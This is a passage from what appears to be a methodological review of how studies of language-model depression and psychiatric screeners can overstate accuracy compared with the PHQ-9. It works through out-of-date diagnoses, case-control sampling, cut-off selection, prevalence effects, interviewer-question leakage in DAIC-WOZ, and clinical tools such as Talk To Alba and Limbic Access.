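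Asking whether the diagnosis is "ongoing", as the Alba study did, only partly solves this. The DSM-5 lets clinicians record major depressive disorder as "in full remission" after two months without significant symptoms. A person who feels well on an antidepressant could therefore truthfully report an ongoing diagnosis and score only 2 on the PHQ-9.

The timing in the Alba study may also have favoured the model. The rating-scale scores came from the earlier study, but Sikström and colleagues asked participants about their diagnoses again straight after the AI interview. If they used those later answers as the reference standard, the diagnoses were collected in the same session as the interview but later than the scale scores. They have a record of who was in treatment when the earlier study began, so they could check whether the scales did worse among treated people.

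The mismatch matters most for episodic disorders such as depression, because people can be well for years between episodes. Autism is lifelong and ADHD often lasts into adulthood, so an old diagnosis of either is more likely to still apply. Bipolar disorder is a lasting diagnosis, but the person's mood may be normal in any given fortnight. Some scales allow for this by covering more than the present. In the Alba study, the bipolar scale covers any period in a person's life, and the autism scale includes childhood.

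### A worked example

Suppose a study compares 100 people who have a depression label with 100 people who have never been ill. Of the 100 with the label, 40 have recovered. A rating scale is right about people's current state 85% of the time, whether they are ill or well.

1. Of the 60 people who are still ill, the scale flags 0.85 × 60 = 51.
2. Of the 40 who have recovered, it flags 0.15 × 40 = 6.
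3. The researchers see 57 of the 100 labelled people flagged, and report a sensitivity of 0.57.
4. Of the 100 who have never been ill, the scale clears 85, so they report a specificity of 0.85.

Suppose a language model detects a psychiatric history in 80% of the labelled people, whether or not they are still ill, and wrongly flags 15% of those who have never been ill. The researchers report a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, and conclude that the model is much better than the scale.

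| Group | People | Flagged by scale | Flagged by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, still ill | 60 | 51 | 48 |
| Labelled, recovered | 40 | 6 | 32 |
| Never ill | 100 | 15 | 15 |

For detecting current depression, the scale's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85. The model has a sensitivity of 48 / 60 = 0.80 and a specificity of (8 + 85) / 140 = 0.66, because it flags 32 of the 40 people who have recovered. About 71% of the people the scale flags are currently ill, compared with 51% of those the model flags.

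If r is the share of labelled people who have recovered, the earlier formula for label errors gives the scale an apparent sensitivity of 0.85 − 0.70r. The model's apparent sensitivity is 0.80 whatever r is, so the model appears more sensitive than the scale once more than about 7% of the labelled people have recovered.

The example slightly understates the scale's apparent sensitivity, because many people who no longer meet the criteria for depression still have some symptoms. If the scale flagged 30% of the recovered group instead of 15%, its apparent sensitivity would be 0.63.

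Patients who have recovered but still have a diagnosis on record lower a scale's apparent sensitivity but not its specificity, which is calculated from people without the diagnosis. Out-of-date diagnoses can therefore explain only part of the PHQ-9's poor results in the Alba study. If the scale's true sensitivity and specificity were both 0.85, recovery in 27% of the people with a depression diagnosis would be enough to lower its apparent sensitivity to the reported 0.66, but no amount of recovery in that group would lower its specificity to the reported 0.43.

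Out-of-date diagnoses also can't explain the result of Jin and colleagues, whose participants had just had appointments at the centre that diagnosed them.

### How often diagnoses stop applying

The assumption that 40% have recovered is only an illustration, and the real figure will depend on how researchers recruit people. *Respondents' report of a clinician-diagnosed depression in health surveys* (Maske, Hapke and colleagues, 2017) gives some idea of how far a reported diagnosis can be from a person's current state. It used data from 4,382 adults in a German survey. A physician asked them whether a doctor or psychotherapist had ever diagnosed them with depression and, if so, whether it had been present in the last 12 months. Typically about six weeks later, the participants took a fully structured diagnostic interview that also covered the last 12 months.

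Of the 249 people who reported depression in the last year, 73% met the criteria for some mental disorder, but only about 37% met those for major depression, by a rough calculation from the published subgroups. The share was 63% among people aged 18 to 29 and 30% among those aged 65 to 79.

Participants also filled in the PHQ-9 on both occasions, and only 64 of the 249 (26%) scored 10 or more both times. A researcher who treated the reported diagnoses as correct and required both scores to be 10 or more would conclude that the PHQ-9 misses about three-quarters of people with depression. A single PHQ-9 would have flagged more of them, but probably still far fewer than the 85% it finds when checked against a current, semi-structured interview.

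The survey can't show how much of the gap is due to recovery. Its interview covered a whole year, so someone who had recovered two months earlier should still have met the criteria. Some of the diagnoses were probably wrong from the start, and some people may have had milder symptoms or forgotten them. Maske and colleagues suggest that doctors overdiagnose depression in older patients, but that older people may also under-report symptoms in this kind of interview. Whatever the reason, the share who were depressed on the day of the survey must have been lower than the share who had been depressed at some point in the year.

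*Risk of Bias from Inclusion of Currently Diagnosed or Treated Patients* (Rice and Thombs, 2016) cites US research on older primary care patients who had a doctor's diagnosis of depression or a prescription for an antidepressant. Fewer than 20% of them met the criteria for major depression. Rice and Thombs treat this as evidence of overdiagnosis and overtreatment, but some of these patients may have been well because their treatment was working.

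Memory can bias self-reported diagnoses in the opposite direction. According to *Resemblance of Symptoms for Major Depression Assessed at Interview*, people's current mood affects whether they recall an earlier episode of depression. If people who feel low now are more likely to report past depression, the PHQ-9 will agree with those reports better than it would with an accurate history.

Clinicians also revise diagnoses. Researchers measure this with prospective consistency, which *Diagnostic change 10 years after a first episode of psychosis* defines as the share of people given a diagnosis at the start who still have it at follow-up. *Diagnostic variability of mental disorders in adolescence* (Magno, Martella and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 patients aged 17 to 19 in eight European countries for two years as they reached the upper age limit of child services.

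| Main diagnosis at the start | People | Same diagnosis two years later |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 120 | 94% |
| Autism | 109 | 90% |
| Anxiety or trauma-related disorder | 193 | 88% |
| Depression | 161 | 81% |

Of the 31 people whose depression diagnosis changed, 11 were rediagnosed with bipolar disorder. They were most of the 14 people with that diagnosis at the end. If a dataset still listed them under depression, a screener that correctly identified bipolar disorder would be scored as wrong.

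These figures include changes from one diagnosis to another but not recovery, because Magno and colleagues left out people who no longer had any diagnosis. They also carried the previous diagnosis forward when one was missing at follow-up, which makes diagnoses look more stable. Two years is also a short follow-up. They cite an eight-year study of 431 children with ADHD in which just over half kept the diagnosis, so even the diagnosis of a fairly lasting disorder can become out of date.

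Diagnostic stability varies much more across psychiatry as a whole. *Diagnostic stability and long-term outcomes of acute and transient psychotic disorders*, a meta-analysis of brief psychotic episodes, found that only 41% of patients kept that diagnosis. *Diagnostic stability in children and adolescents with bipolar disorder* found that only about 7% of 519 young people had moved to a psychotic disorder within six months, with similar figures up to five years. Even a diagnosis that never changes doesn't show how a person has felt over the last two weeks.

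### Signs of past illness in free text

When people write or talk about their mental health, they often mention a past diagnosis, drug, therapist or hospital stay, as some participants in the Alba study may have done. Some screeners ask for this information directly. One of the three written answers in Wiebel and colleagues' screener was about medical history. Asking about this is reasonable when judging how much support someone needs, but it would be a problem in a test of current depression.

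A careful clinician would take the sentence "I've felt much better since I started sertraline" (a common antidepressant) as a sign of recovery. A regression trained on lifetime diagnoses would probably treat it as a sign of depression, because most people who mention sertraline have a psychiatric diagnosis. A chat model not trained on these labels could do something similar if its instructions don't clearly separate current from past illness.

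This would be especially harmful if a clinic used the model to monitor treatment. A patient who starts medication and therapy may mention both, which could raise their score even as their symptoms improve.

Researchers could measure how much a model relies on these clues by removing them and scoring the texts again. They would have to remove drug names, references to therapy and phrases such as "when I was ill" as well as the names of disorders, because these also reveal a person's history. Deleting words can make any text harder to interpret, so they should also score a version with the same number of unrelated words removed.

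They also need to know who is currently ill, or they may misread the result. In the worked example, suppose that after the deletions the model flags 45 of the 60 people who are still ill, 8 of the 40 who have recovered, and the same 15 who have never been ill. Its true sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.75, but its true specificity rises from 0.66 to 0.84, so for most purposes it has become a better test of current depression. Measured against the out-of-date diagnoses, however, its sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.53, which looks like a serious loss.

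Another option is to add a sentence such as "I saw a therapist in 2019" to otherwise unchanged texts by people who are well. If many of them now screen positive, the model is responding to the mention of past treatment.

### When diagnosed patients make a test look better

Before language models became common, researchers worried that including already diagnosed patients in studies made rating scales look more accurate than they were. In *Risk of bias from inclusion of patients who already have diagnosis*, Thombs, Arthurs and colleagues (2011) found that only eight of 197 studies of depression questionnaires had specifically excluded people who were already diagnosed or in treatment. Rice and Thombs later found that only five of 89 newer studies excluded such patients from any analysis.

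The argument is that patients whose depression is already known don't need screening and tend to have more severe symptoms. Severe symptoms are easier to detect, so including these patients should raise a questionnaire's sensitivity. It also inflates the number of new cases that screening seems to find. In a Dutch programme that Thombs and colleagues describe, 36 of the 71 people found to have major depression were already in treatment.

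Their main calculation can be restated for 1,000 primary care patients, 100 of whom have depression.

1. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.74, a questionnaire flags 85 people with depression and 234 without it. Its positive predictive value is 27%.
2. Suppose doctors already know about 50 of the 100, and that the questionnaire's sensitivity for the other 50 is really about 0.75.
3. It then flags about 38 unrecognised cases and the same 234 people without depression, and the positive predictive value falls to 14%.

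Almost all of this fall in positive predictive value comes from removing the known cases, since it would still have dropped to 15% if sensitivity had stayed at 0.85. The calculation therefore strongly supports the view that screening finds fewer new cases than studies suggest, and this conclusion depends very little on whether known cases inflate sensitivity.

The evidence on sensitivity is mixed. Rice and Thombs found three small studies that analysed accuracy with and without diagnosed or treated patients. In a study of 100 women with cancer, excluding treated patients lowered the sensitivity of two questionnaires by about 10%. In another, of 113 women with breast cancer, the exclusion didn't change sensitivity but lowered the positive predictive value from 21% to 7%. In the third, 15 of the 20 people with depression were already in treatment, which left only five unrecognised cases.

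Negeri and colleagues, a team that included Thombs, had far more data and did not find the predicted inflation. Leaving out these people changed only the PHQ-9's specificity, which rose slightly, so the excluded group apparently had a higher rate of false positives. Many of those false positives were probably people who had partly recovered and still had enough symptoms to score 10 but too few to meet the criteria for depression.

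How already-diagnosed patients affect a scale's measured accuracy therefore depends mainly on the reference standard. When the standard is a current interview, patients who are still severely ill can raise the scale's sensitivity, and patients who have partly recovered can lower its specificity. Both effects appear to be small for the PHQ-9 in the best available data. When the standard is a past diagnosis, everyone who has recovered still counts as a case, so the scale's apparent sensitivity can be much lower.

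Including patients who have already been diagnosed can raise a language model's measured sensitivity, whether the model is compared with recorded diagnoses or with a current interview. Suppose an interview on the same day confirms that 100 people have depression, and that 50 of them are in treatment and mention it. If the model detects 90% of those 50 and 60% of the others, its overall sensitivity will be 75%. In a clinic that screens only people whose depression nobody has recognised, it will be 60%. Using a current interview avoids out-of-date diagnoses but doesn't remove this effect, so researchers also need to report results separately for people with no previous diagnosis or treatment.

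### When a past diagnosis is the right target

Defenders of these studies could rightly reply that, for some decisions, past illness matters and a two-week questionnaire is too narrow. Before prescribing an antidepressant to someone with depression, a psychiatrist needs to know about any past mania, because an antidepressant on its own can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. Past diagnoses also help predict future illness. Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, cite studies suggesting that 15% to 50% of people with one mental disorder may later develop another. A relapse-prevention service would want to find the 32 recovered people whom the model flagged in the worked example.

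But then the PHQ-9 is the wrong test to compare with the model, since it was never meant to detect past depression. A fairer comparison is the question "Has a clinician ever diagnosed you with depression?" In a study like Alba's, that question would have a sensitivity and specificity of 1, because its answer is the reference standard. A model adds very little if it needs a long conversation to infer something people would tell a clinic when asked.

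A model could be more useful for finding past episodes that nobody diagnosed, such as a period of mania that the person remembers only as a productive summer. To test this, researchers would need a diagnostic interview and a rating scale that both cover the person's whole life, and preferably medical records to fill gaps in the person's memory.

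## Samples that do not resemble the clinic

Even when every diagnosis is correct and up to date, a test's measured accuracy depends on who took part in the study. Recruiting online or reusing a public dataset affects how many participants are ill, how severe their illness is and what the healthy group is like. In the Alba study, 82% of participants had a disorder. Differences between samples can easily be larger than the reported differences between screeners and scales.

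### Prevalence and predictive value

Suppose 2,000 people take a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85. If half of them are ill, the test flags 850 of the 1,000 ill people and 150 of the 1,000 others, so its positive predictive value is 0.85. If 10% are ill, it flags 170 of 200 ill people and 270 of 1,800 others, and the predictive value falls to 0.39. If 5% are ill, it flags 85 of 100 ill people and 285 of 1,900 others, and the predictive value is 0.23.

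A positive result multiplies the odds of illness by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.7. When half the sample is ill, the odds rise from 1:1 to 5.7:1. When 5% are ill, they rise from 1:19 to only 5.7:19. At the same sensitivity, the test would need a specificity of about 0.992 for its predictive value to reach 0.85 in the sample with 5% ill.

The predictive value of both scales and screeners depends on how common the illness is in the sample, so comparing values from different samples can mislead. A screener with a predictive value of 0.85 in a sample where half the people are ill could be exactly as good as a PHQ-9 with a predictive value of 0.23 in primary care. Jin and colleagues' ChatGPT-4o interview had a predictive value of 0.71 in a sample where 24% of people had depression. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its predictive value would be 0.29 in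 a sample where 5% had depression.

### Accuracy and the commoner answer

Accuracy, the share of people a test classifies correctly, has a different problem. The table shows several performance measures for the same test, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, as the disorder becomes rarer.

| Share of people ill | Accuracy of the test | Accuracy of "no" for everyone | F1 | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
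|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

In the last two rows, a program that never flags anyone has higher accuracy than this test. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) and the AUC avoid this problem. Any program that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 on both, and neither measure changes with prevalence alone.

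Kappa gives such a program 0, but it also falls as a disorder becomes rarer, so a kappa from one sample is hard to compare with a kappa from another. The same is true of F1, which is common in computer science. It combines the positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

F1 gives 0 to a program that flags nobody. However, a program that flags everybody scores 0.67 when half the sample is ill.

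*Aiding Large Language Models Using Clinical Scoresheets for Neurobehavioral Diagnostic Classification* (Lin, Rasool and colleagues, 2025) shows how far accuracy and F1 can diverge. The study used GPT-4o to classify people as depressed or not in DAIC-WOZ, the public set of 189 interviews that the experiment with 880 set-ups also used. GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.9%, but answering "not depressed" for everyone would have given 70.4%, because 133 of the 189 people were controls. Its F1 was 8%. These figures imply that it found only two or three of the 56 people with depression.

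An F1 score can also look respectable when sensitivity is low. In *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2023) tested Med-PaLM 2, a Google model trained on medical text, on 115 transcripts from the same project. Measured against a self-report checklist for PTSD, the model had an accuracy of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.98, but a sensitivity of only 0.30. The published F1 is 0.64. A positive predictive value of 0.88 and a sensitivity of 0.30 give an F1 of 0.45, so the published figure is probably an average of the F1 scores for people with and without PTSD.

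Averages raise a similar issue when there are more than two groups. Shewcraft, Schwarz and Micsinai Balan (2025), in *Algorithmic Classification of Psychiatric Disorder–Related Spontaneous Communication Using Large Language Model Embeddings*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven Reddit forums a post came from. The depression forum had 11,513 posts and the bipolar forum 1,711. The researchers gave posts from small forums more weight, which reduces a classifier's bias towards large ones. The classifier still found 81% of the depression posts but only 50% of the bipolar ones. The average across all seven forums was 73% when weighted by forum size and 68% when each forum counted equally.

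The AUCs in that study ranged from 0.89 to 0.97, but they aren't directly comparable with an accuracy of 0.73 because each measures performance on an easier task, telling one forum's posts from all the others. The AUC handles class imbalance well, but a clinic can't use it to work out how often the classifier would choose the right disorder out of seven.

### Clear cases and healthy volunteers

Researchers can conveniently build a dataset by recruiting people with an established diagnosis and healthy volunteers, a form of case-control sampling. This leaves out the people who are hardest to classify, such as people with mild depression and people whose insomnia, grief or panic attacks resemble depression. Sensitivity rises because established cases tend to be severe, and specificity rises because healthy volunteers have few symptoms of any kind.

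In *Utility and limitations of PHQ-9 in a clinic specializing in psychiatric care*, Inoue, Tanaka and colleagues (2012) gave the PHQ-9 to 153 consecutive new psychiatric outpatients at a Japanese university hospital. A psychiatrist who had not seen the scores diagnosed each patient the same day. At the usual cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9 flagged 47 of the 50 people in a current depressive episode, but also 52 of the 103 others. Its specificity was therefore 0.50, compared with 0.85 in the pooled studies that left out psychiatric settings.

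A third of these patients were depressed, so low prevalence does not explain why the positive predictive value was only 0.47. With a specificity of 0.85, it would have been about 0.75. Even the stricter scoring rule, which requires at least five frequent symptoms, flagged five of the six patients with eating disorders, five of the seven with adjustment disorders (distress after a stressful event) and five of the 11 with insomnia. Inoue and colleagues explain that the people this rule wrongly flagged had a depressed mood, but not continuously for two weeks.

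Testing a screener on patients and healthy volunteers does not show whether it can tell apart the disorders seen in a clinic. In Tabesh and colleagues' study, language methods were much better at telling people with depression from healthy people than at telling depression from anxiety. The Reddit study's task was also easier because no user had posted in more than one of the seven forums. Many patients have more than one disorder, but the classifier was never tested on anyone known to belong in two groups.

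Two large studies of medical tests in general have measured the effect of case-control sampling using the relative diagnostic odds ratio, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds that an ill person tests positive divided by the odds that a healthy person does. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, it is (0.85 / 0.15) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 32. The relative ratio is the average ratio in studies with a design flaw divided by the average in studies without it. A value above 1 means the flaw makes tests look better.

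The earlier study covered 218 evaluations of tests. Those that compared ill people with a separate control group had a relative ratio of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). The later study covered 487 evaluations and found a ratio of 4.9 for those that compared severe cases with healthy controls. That estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.6 to 37) because only five evaluations had that design. The inflation was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol problems, which is more like a mental health screener.

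Suppose a screener has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 in a case-control study, which gives an odds ratio of 32. Dividing this by the ratio of 3.0 gives 10.7, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.77. If 10% of a clinic's patients were ill, the screener's positive predictive value would be 0.27 instead of 0.39. This estimate is rough because the ratio of 3.0 is an average over very different tests. The ratio can also miss a flaw that raises sensitivity while lowering specificity.

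The later study found smaller inflation when researchers did not enrol patients consecutively (a ratio of 1.5) or used existing data (1.6). Collections of old social media posts usually have both features.

Case-control sampling also inflates the measured accuracy of scales, so if a screener and a scale are tested on the same case-control sample, both will look too accurate, though not necessarily by the same amount. The comparison is much less fair when researchers take the screener's accuracy from a case-control sample and the scale's from a review of ordinary patients.

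Studies of scales also tend to include patients whose illness is already known, and these patients can easily outnumber the new cases. Rice and Thombs describe two studies that excluded them. One left out 65 such patients with heart disease and found 32 new cases of depression, and the other left out 28 such women with cancer and found 13.

### Cut-offs chosen on one side only

When researchers train a language model on their own participants, its predictions reflect how those people write and how many of them are ill. The researchers often choose the model's cut-off in the same population, but they usually score the PHQ-9 with its published cut-off of 10, which may not suit the sample. The model then has an advantage that doesn't come from analysing language better.

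Part of that advantage is not real, because the best cut-off in a small sample is partly due to luck. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024), using the records of 44,503 participants that Negeri and colleagues had gathered.

1. They treated the whole group as the population, in which the best single cut-off was 8. (It was not 10 because they pooled all types of interview, and they advise clinics not to use this figure.)
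2. They drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people, and did the same for samples of 200, 500 and 1,000.
3. In each sample, they chose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity.
4. They compared the accuracy at that cut-off with the accuracy of a cut-off of 8 in the whole population.

In samples of 100 people, the best cut-off ranged from 2 to 21. Choosing the best cut-off for each sample overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 people, 4.9 with 200, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. The average error in specificity stayed within one point, because most people in each sample did not have depression, which made the specificity estimate steadier. When the researchers used a cut-off of 8 in every sample, neither measure was noticeably biased.

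The rest of the advantage is real, but the scale could gain it too with a different cut-off. Among Inoue and colleagues' patients, raising the PHQ-9's cut-off from 10 to 14 lowered its sensitivity from 0.94 to 0.86 and raised its specificity from 0.50 to 0.67. In the same clinic, a hypothetical screener with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.67 would beat the PHQ-9 at a cut-off of 10 on the sum of the two (1.47 against 1.44). But at a cut-off of 14, the PHQ-9 matches the screener's specificity and finds more of the people with depression. Some of the gain from raising the cut-off may be luck, since Inoue and colleagues chose 14 using the same patients on whom they measured its accuracy.

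A fair comparison gives the model and the scale the same opportunities to fit the data. Researchers can fix both cut-offs before collecting data, or choose both on one group of people and test them on another. If the model is trained on the study's diagnoses, they should also use those diagnoses to fit a regression on the individual PHQ-9 answers, instead of only adding the answers up. They can avoid choosing a cut-off by comparing AUCs, or sensitivities at the same specificity. A clinic that can recalibrate a screener with local data can also recalibrate a scale.

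Jin and colleagues chose the cut-offs for both the language model and the scale on their own 115 participants. That removed the unfairness but probably left both sensitivities too high. Studies of scales alone have the same fault. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 such studies, in which 76% reported a best cut-off that differed from the standard one. In 40% of those, the researchers recommended using the different cut-off.

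### The interviewer's questions in DAIC-WOZ

A model can also learn clues that exist only in one dataset. The best-documented example comes from DAIC-WOZ, in which a person controls an animated interviewer, Ellie, by choosing from 191 set phrases. Many researchers have trained models on both sides of these conversations, on the theory that the questions help a model interpret the answers.

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, tested this by training some models on the participants' words alone and others on Ellie's alone. They used a Longformer, a relative of BERT for long documents, and a graph network, which relies more on keywords. The evaluation set had 35 people, 12 of them with depression. The table gives the average of the F1 scores for people with and without depression, and the numbers of errors consistent with those scores.

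| Text the model saw | Longformer, F1 | Errors | Graph network, F1 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's words only | 0.72 | 9 | 0.85 | 5 |
| Ellie's words only | 0.84 | 5 | 0.88 | 4 |

The graph network's lead when using Ellie's words is only one person, which is too small to show which side of the conversation is more informative. Models could do this well without any of the participant's words, which is the striking result.

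They managed it because Ellie's questions depend on the participant's answers. Ellie may ask participants whether they have ever been diagnosed with depression. If someone says yes, Ellie asks how long ago that was, whether they still go to therapy and why they stopped, so the follow-up questions reveal the answer. In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues print, the graph network relied on four of Ellie's questions and ignored the one about diagnosis itself. The Longformer did equally well with only the second half of Ellie's side of the interview, where most of these follow-up questions come, but its F1 fell to 0.60 with only the first half.

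The researchers reached an F1 of 0.90 by flagging people only when both graph networks flagged them. This was the highest score published at the time for a method using only the text of these interviews, and it corresponds to three errors in 35 people. They presented it as a demonstration of the bias, not as a better screener, because the clue the models relied on would be missing in a clinic that asked different follow-up questions. The models had largely learned who had a psychiatric history, and that history is also a poor indicator of current depression.

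*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two more datasets, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS. E-DAIC is an extension of DAIC-WOZ with an automatic interviewer. ANDROIDS contains Italian interviews with 64 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression and 52 controls of similar age, sex and education. On ANDROIDS, a Longformer had an F1 of 0.98 using only the interviewers' words and 0.79 using only the participants'. The graph network relied on questions about family, work and the past week in that dataset.

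An F1 of 0.98 is suspiciously high, and the interviewer's questions may not fully explain it. ANDROIDS has no official transcripts, so the researchers treated all the audio between a participant's turns as the interviewer's and transcribed it automatically. That audio would include pauses. Some of the "interviewer" lines in their examples, such as "Thanks for watching!", look like phrases that transcription software invents during silence. If people with depression paused more, the supposed interviewer text could contain information about the participants.

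Rating scales largely avoid this problem. The PHQ-9 total is the sum of nine answers, under a rule its developers set long ago, so it can't adapt to quirks in a new dataset. A prompted chat model can't learn those quirks either unless someone trains it on the labels. But it can still pick up clues from Ellie's follow-up questions if researchers give it the whole conversation, as Lin, Rasool and colleagues did. Giving it only the participant's words removes the most obvious clues, though people often repeat part of a question when they answer.

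Removing clues can also create new ones. In the Reddit study, the researchers deleted posts that named their forum's topic, such as those in the depression forum that contained "depress". They seem to have applied each rule only within its own forum. If so, any remaining post that contained "depress" came from one of the other six forums, and the classifier could have learned that.

### New people and new sites

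Watawana and colleagues also tested their DAIC-WOZ models on the dataset's 47 official test interviews, which they had not used to choose between versions of each model. They measured performance with F1 scores averaged over the two groups.

| Model | Text | 35 development interviews | 47 test interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | Participant | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Graph network | Interviewer | 0.88 | 0.62 |
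| Longformer | Participant | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Longformer | Interviewer | 0.73 | 0.53 |

A model that labelled nobody depressed would score about 0.40 on this measure. The graph networks lost more than half of their lead over that baseline on the test interviews, even though these came from the same laboratory and used the same interviewer and questions. Much of the drop probably comes from choosing the best version of each model using only 35 people. The Longformer given participants' words held up best, which is mildly encouraging for models that process whole passages instead of keywords.

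A move to a new clinic changes far more than this, and there is little direct evidence about it. Gu and colleagues' frozen models worked well on new people more than three years later, but those people answered the same questions in the same formats. Rosenman, Wolf and Hendler (2024), in *LLM Questionnaire Completion for Automatic Psychiatric Assessment*, had GPT-3.5 fill in questionnaires as if it were the interviewee, then trained a statistical model to predict PHQ-8 scores from the answers. On E-DAIC's test interviews, the average squared error was 20.4, against 42.8 for guessing the mean score. They acknowledge that validating the method only on E-DAIC and DAIC-WOZ limits how far the result generalises. E-DAIC is an extension of DAIC-WOZ, so doing well on both is weak evidence about a new site.

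*Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) describes DAIC-WOZ as a small, noisy dataset that is prone to leakage, meaning that information about the right answer can slip into a model's input. The paper therefore sensibly uses the interviews to compare methods under controlled conditions and draws no conclusion about whether the methods are ready for clinics.

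The PHQ-9's accuracy also varies between sites. Across the 100 studies that Negeri and colleagues pooled, the best cut-off ranged from 3 to 18, though Levis and colleagues' simulation suggests that small samples could explain much of this variation. The PHQ-9's advantage is that a clinic can use those studies to see how it performed in many settings with a fixed scoring rule, whereas a newly trained screener may have been tested in only one setting.

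### Accuracy by sex, language and ethnicity

Scales also perform differently across groups of patients. Negeri and colleagues found that the PHQ-9's specificity was 0 to 10 percentage points higher for men than for women, with a median of 3, across interview types and cut-offs. It was 0 to 12 points higher for people aged 60 or over than for younger people, with a median of 5. If specificity is 0.85 for women and 0.88 for men, the scale wrongly flags 150 of every 1,000 women without depression and 120 of every 1,000 men without it.

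For language-model screeners, the published differences are often harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 Mini was more accurate about depression in men than in women (0.91 against 0.82), but a difference in prevalence alone could explain this. If the model's overall sensitivity of 0.28 and specificity of 0.96 applied equally to both sexes, the same gap would appear if about 7% of the men and 21% of the women had depression. Sensitivity and specificity would have to be reported separately for each sex to show whether the model works less well for women.

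A model can also use a participant's sex to predict depression. Burdisso and colleagues cite earlier research showing that gender bias in DAIC-WOZ had inflated results. If a larger share of the women in a dataset are depressed than the men, for example, a model can gain accuracy by treating signs that a speaker is female as signs of depression. It would then wrongly flag more women and miss more depressed men.

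Most of the research covers only a few languages. Of the 201 studies that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed, 153 used English text, 29 used Chinese, and seven used Arabic, the next most common. About half of the studies of English text did not state which language they used. High accuracy in English is weak evidence of accuracy in another language, since Xu and Hu found that switching the prompt from English to Chinese made models underestimate depression more often.

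There is even less evidence on ethnicity. Bleuze and colleagues cite research in which language models suggested, without medical justification, different diagnoses and treatments for fictional patients of different ethnicities and genders. Such experiments show that a model can treat people unequally, but not how many real patients it would misclassify.

Differences in sensitivity between groups are hard to detect, largely because doing so takes a large sample. Researchers need about 250 people with depression in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.75. At a prevalence of 10%, they would have to screen about 5,000 people to compare two groups. The PHQ-9 meta-analysis included 4,541 cases of major depression, enough to look for differences of this size, but a screener study with 28 cases has too few.

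## Use in clinics and the design of a fair test

Clinics in Sweden and England already use AI tools to question patients before an appointment. The English tools collect PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores as well as the patient's own words, so they supplement the scales. The largest study of outcomes mainly shows what happens when clinicians get this information early. To find out whether a model detects disorders better than a scale, researchers would need a different kind of study, with far more cases than the comparisons so far have had.

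### Tools in use

Swedish clinics use Talk To Alba, the platform behind the Alba study. According to Lund University, its AI interview can propose any diagnosis in the DSM-5 and justify it from the manual's criteria. The platform also offers cognitive behavioural therapy and writes appointment notes. Sikström, its founder, says patients could do the interview at home before seeing a clinician, and describes it as a complement to the psychologist or physician. Because the Alba study relied on self-reported diagnoses, it doesn't show how accurate the interview's proposed diagnoses are for the clinics' patients.

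In England, people can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the public service for anxiety and depression, through a chatbot on a local service's website. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, assessed two of these chatbots, Limbic Access and Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, in *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025). Both collect answers to the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and a scale of how much symptoms interfere with daily life, then send a report to the clinician who will assess the patient. NICE reported that about 40% of Talking Therapies services used Limbic Access, while Limbic claims to have served 45% of them and more than 500,000 patients.

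Limbic Access also predicts the patient's main problem. Its model takes free text, questionnaire scores, demographic details and signs from the patient's behaviour, and ranks eight common diagnoses by probability. According to a trial registry entry that Veeva republishes, the chatbot then gives up to two extra questionnaires about specific anxiety disorders. Since the model's inputs include questionnaire scores, we can't tell from its accuracy whether free text works better than a scale.

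In *Improving the Quality of Clinical Assessments in Talking Therapies Through Machine Learning* (2024), Limbic claims that its tool identifies common conditions "with 93% accuracy". This means that the patient's actual diagnosis was one of the model's top two in 93% of cases. That is a sensible way to judge a model that picks extra questionnaires, but a generous measure of diagnosis. If depression and generalised anxiety disorder made up 60% of diagnoses, a program that named those two for every patient would score 60%.

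Some of the diagnoses may also be wrong. In NICE's *Draft Guidance Themed Comments*, NHS England says that Talking Therapies services often mistake OCD, panic disorder, social anxiety disorder and PTSD for depression or generalised anxiety disorder. If Limbic used these services' routine diagnoses as its standard, a model that made the same mistakes would be marked correct. Clinicians may also have seen the model's suggestion before making some of the diagnoses.

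NICE left diagnosis out of its assessment because the Talking Therapies manual says services should not assign a diagnostic code until a clinician has fully assessed the patient.

In *AI and the Future of Psychiatry*, Correll (2026) still describes interviews with an avatar before a hospital visit as a possibility in the United States. Correll, a psychiatrist who is developing decision-support software, imagines patients correcting the avatar's summary before a clinician sees it.

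### Outcomes for patients

Only seven of the 66 studies that Leung and colleagues reviewed were prospective. Four tested support for treatment or training, one was a simulated training exercise, and two concerned screening. The screening studies were Hur and colleagues' work on sentiment and Jin and colleagues' ChatGPT-4o interview. Neither measured whether the model changed who got referred or treated.

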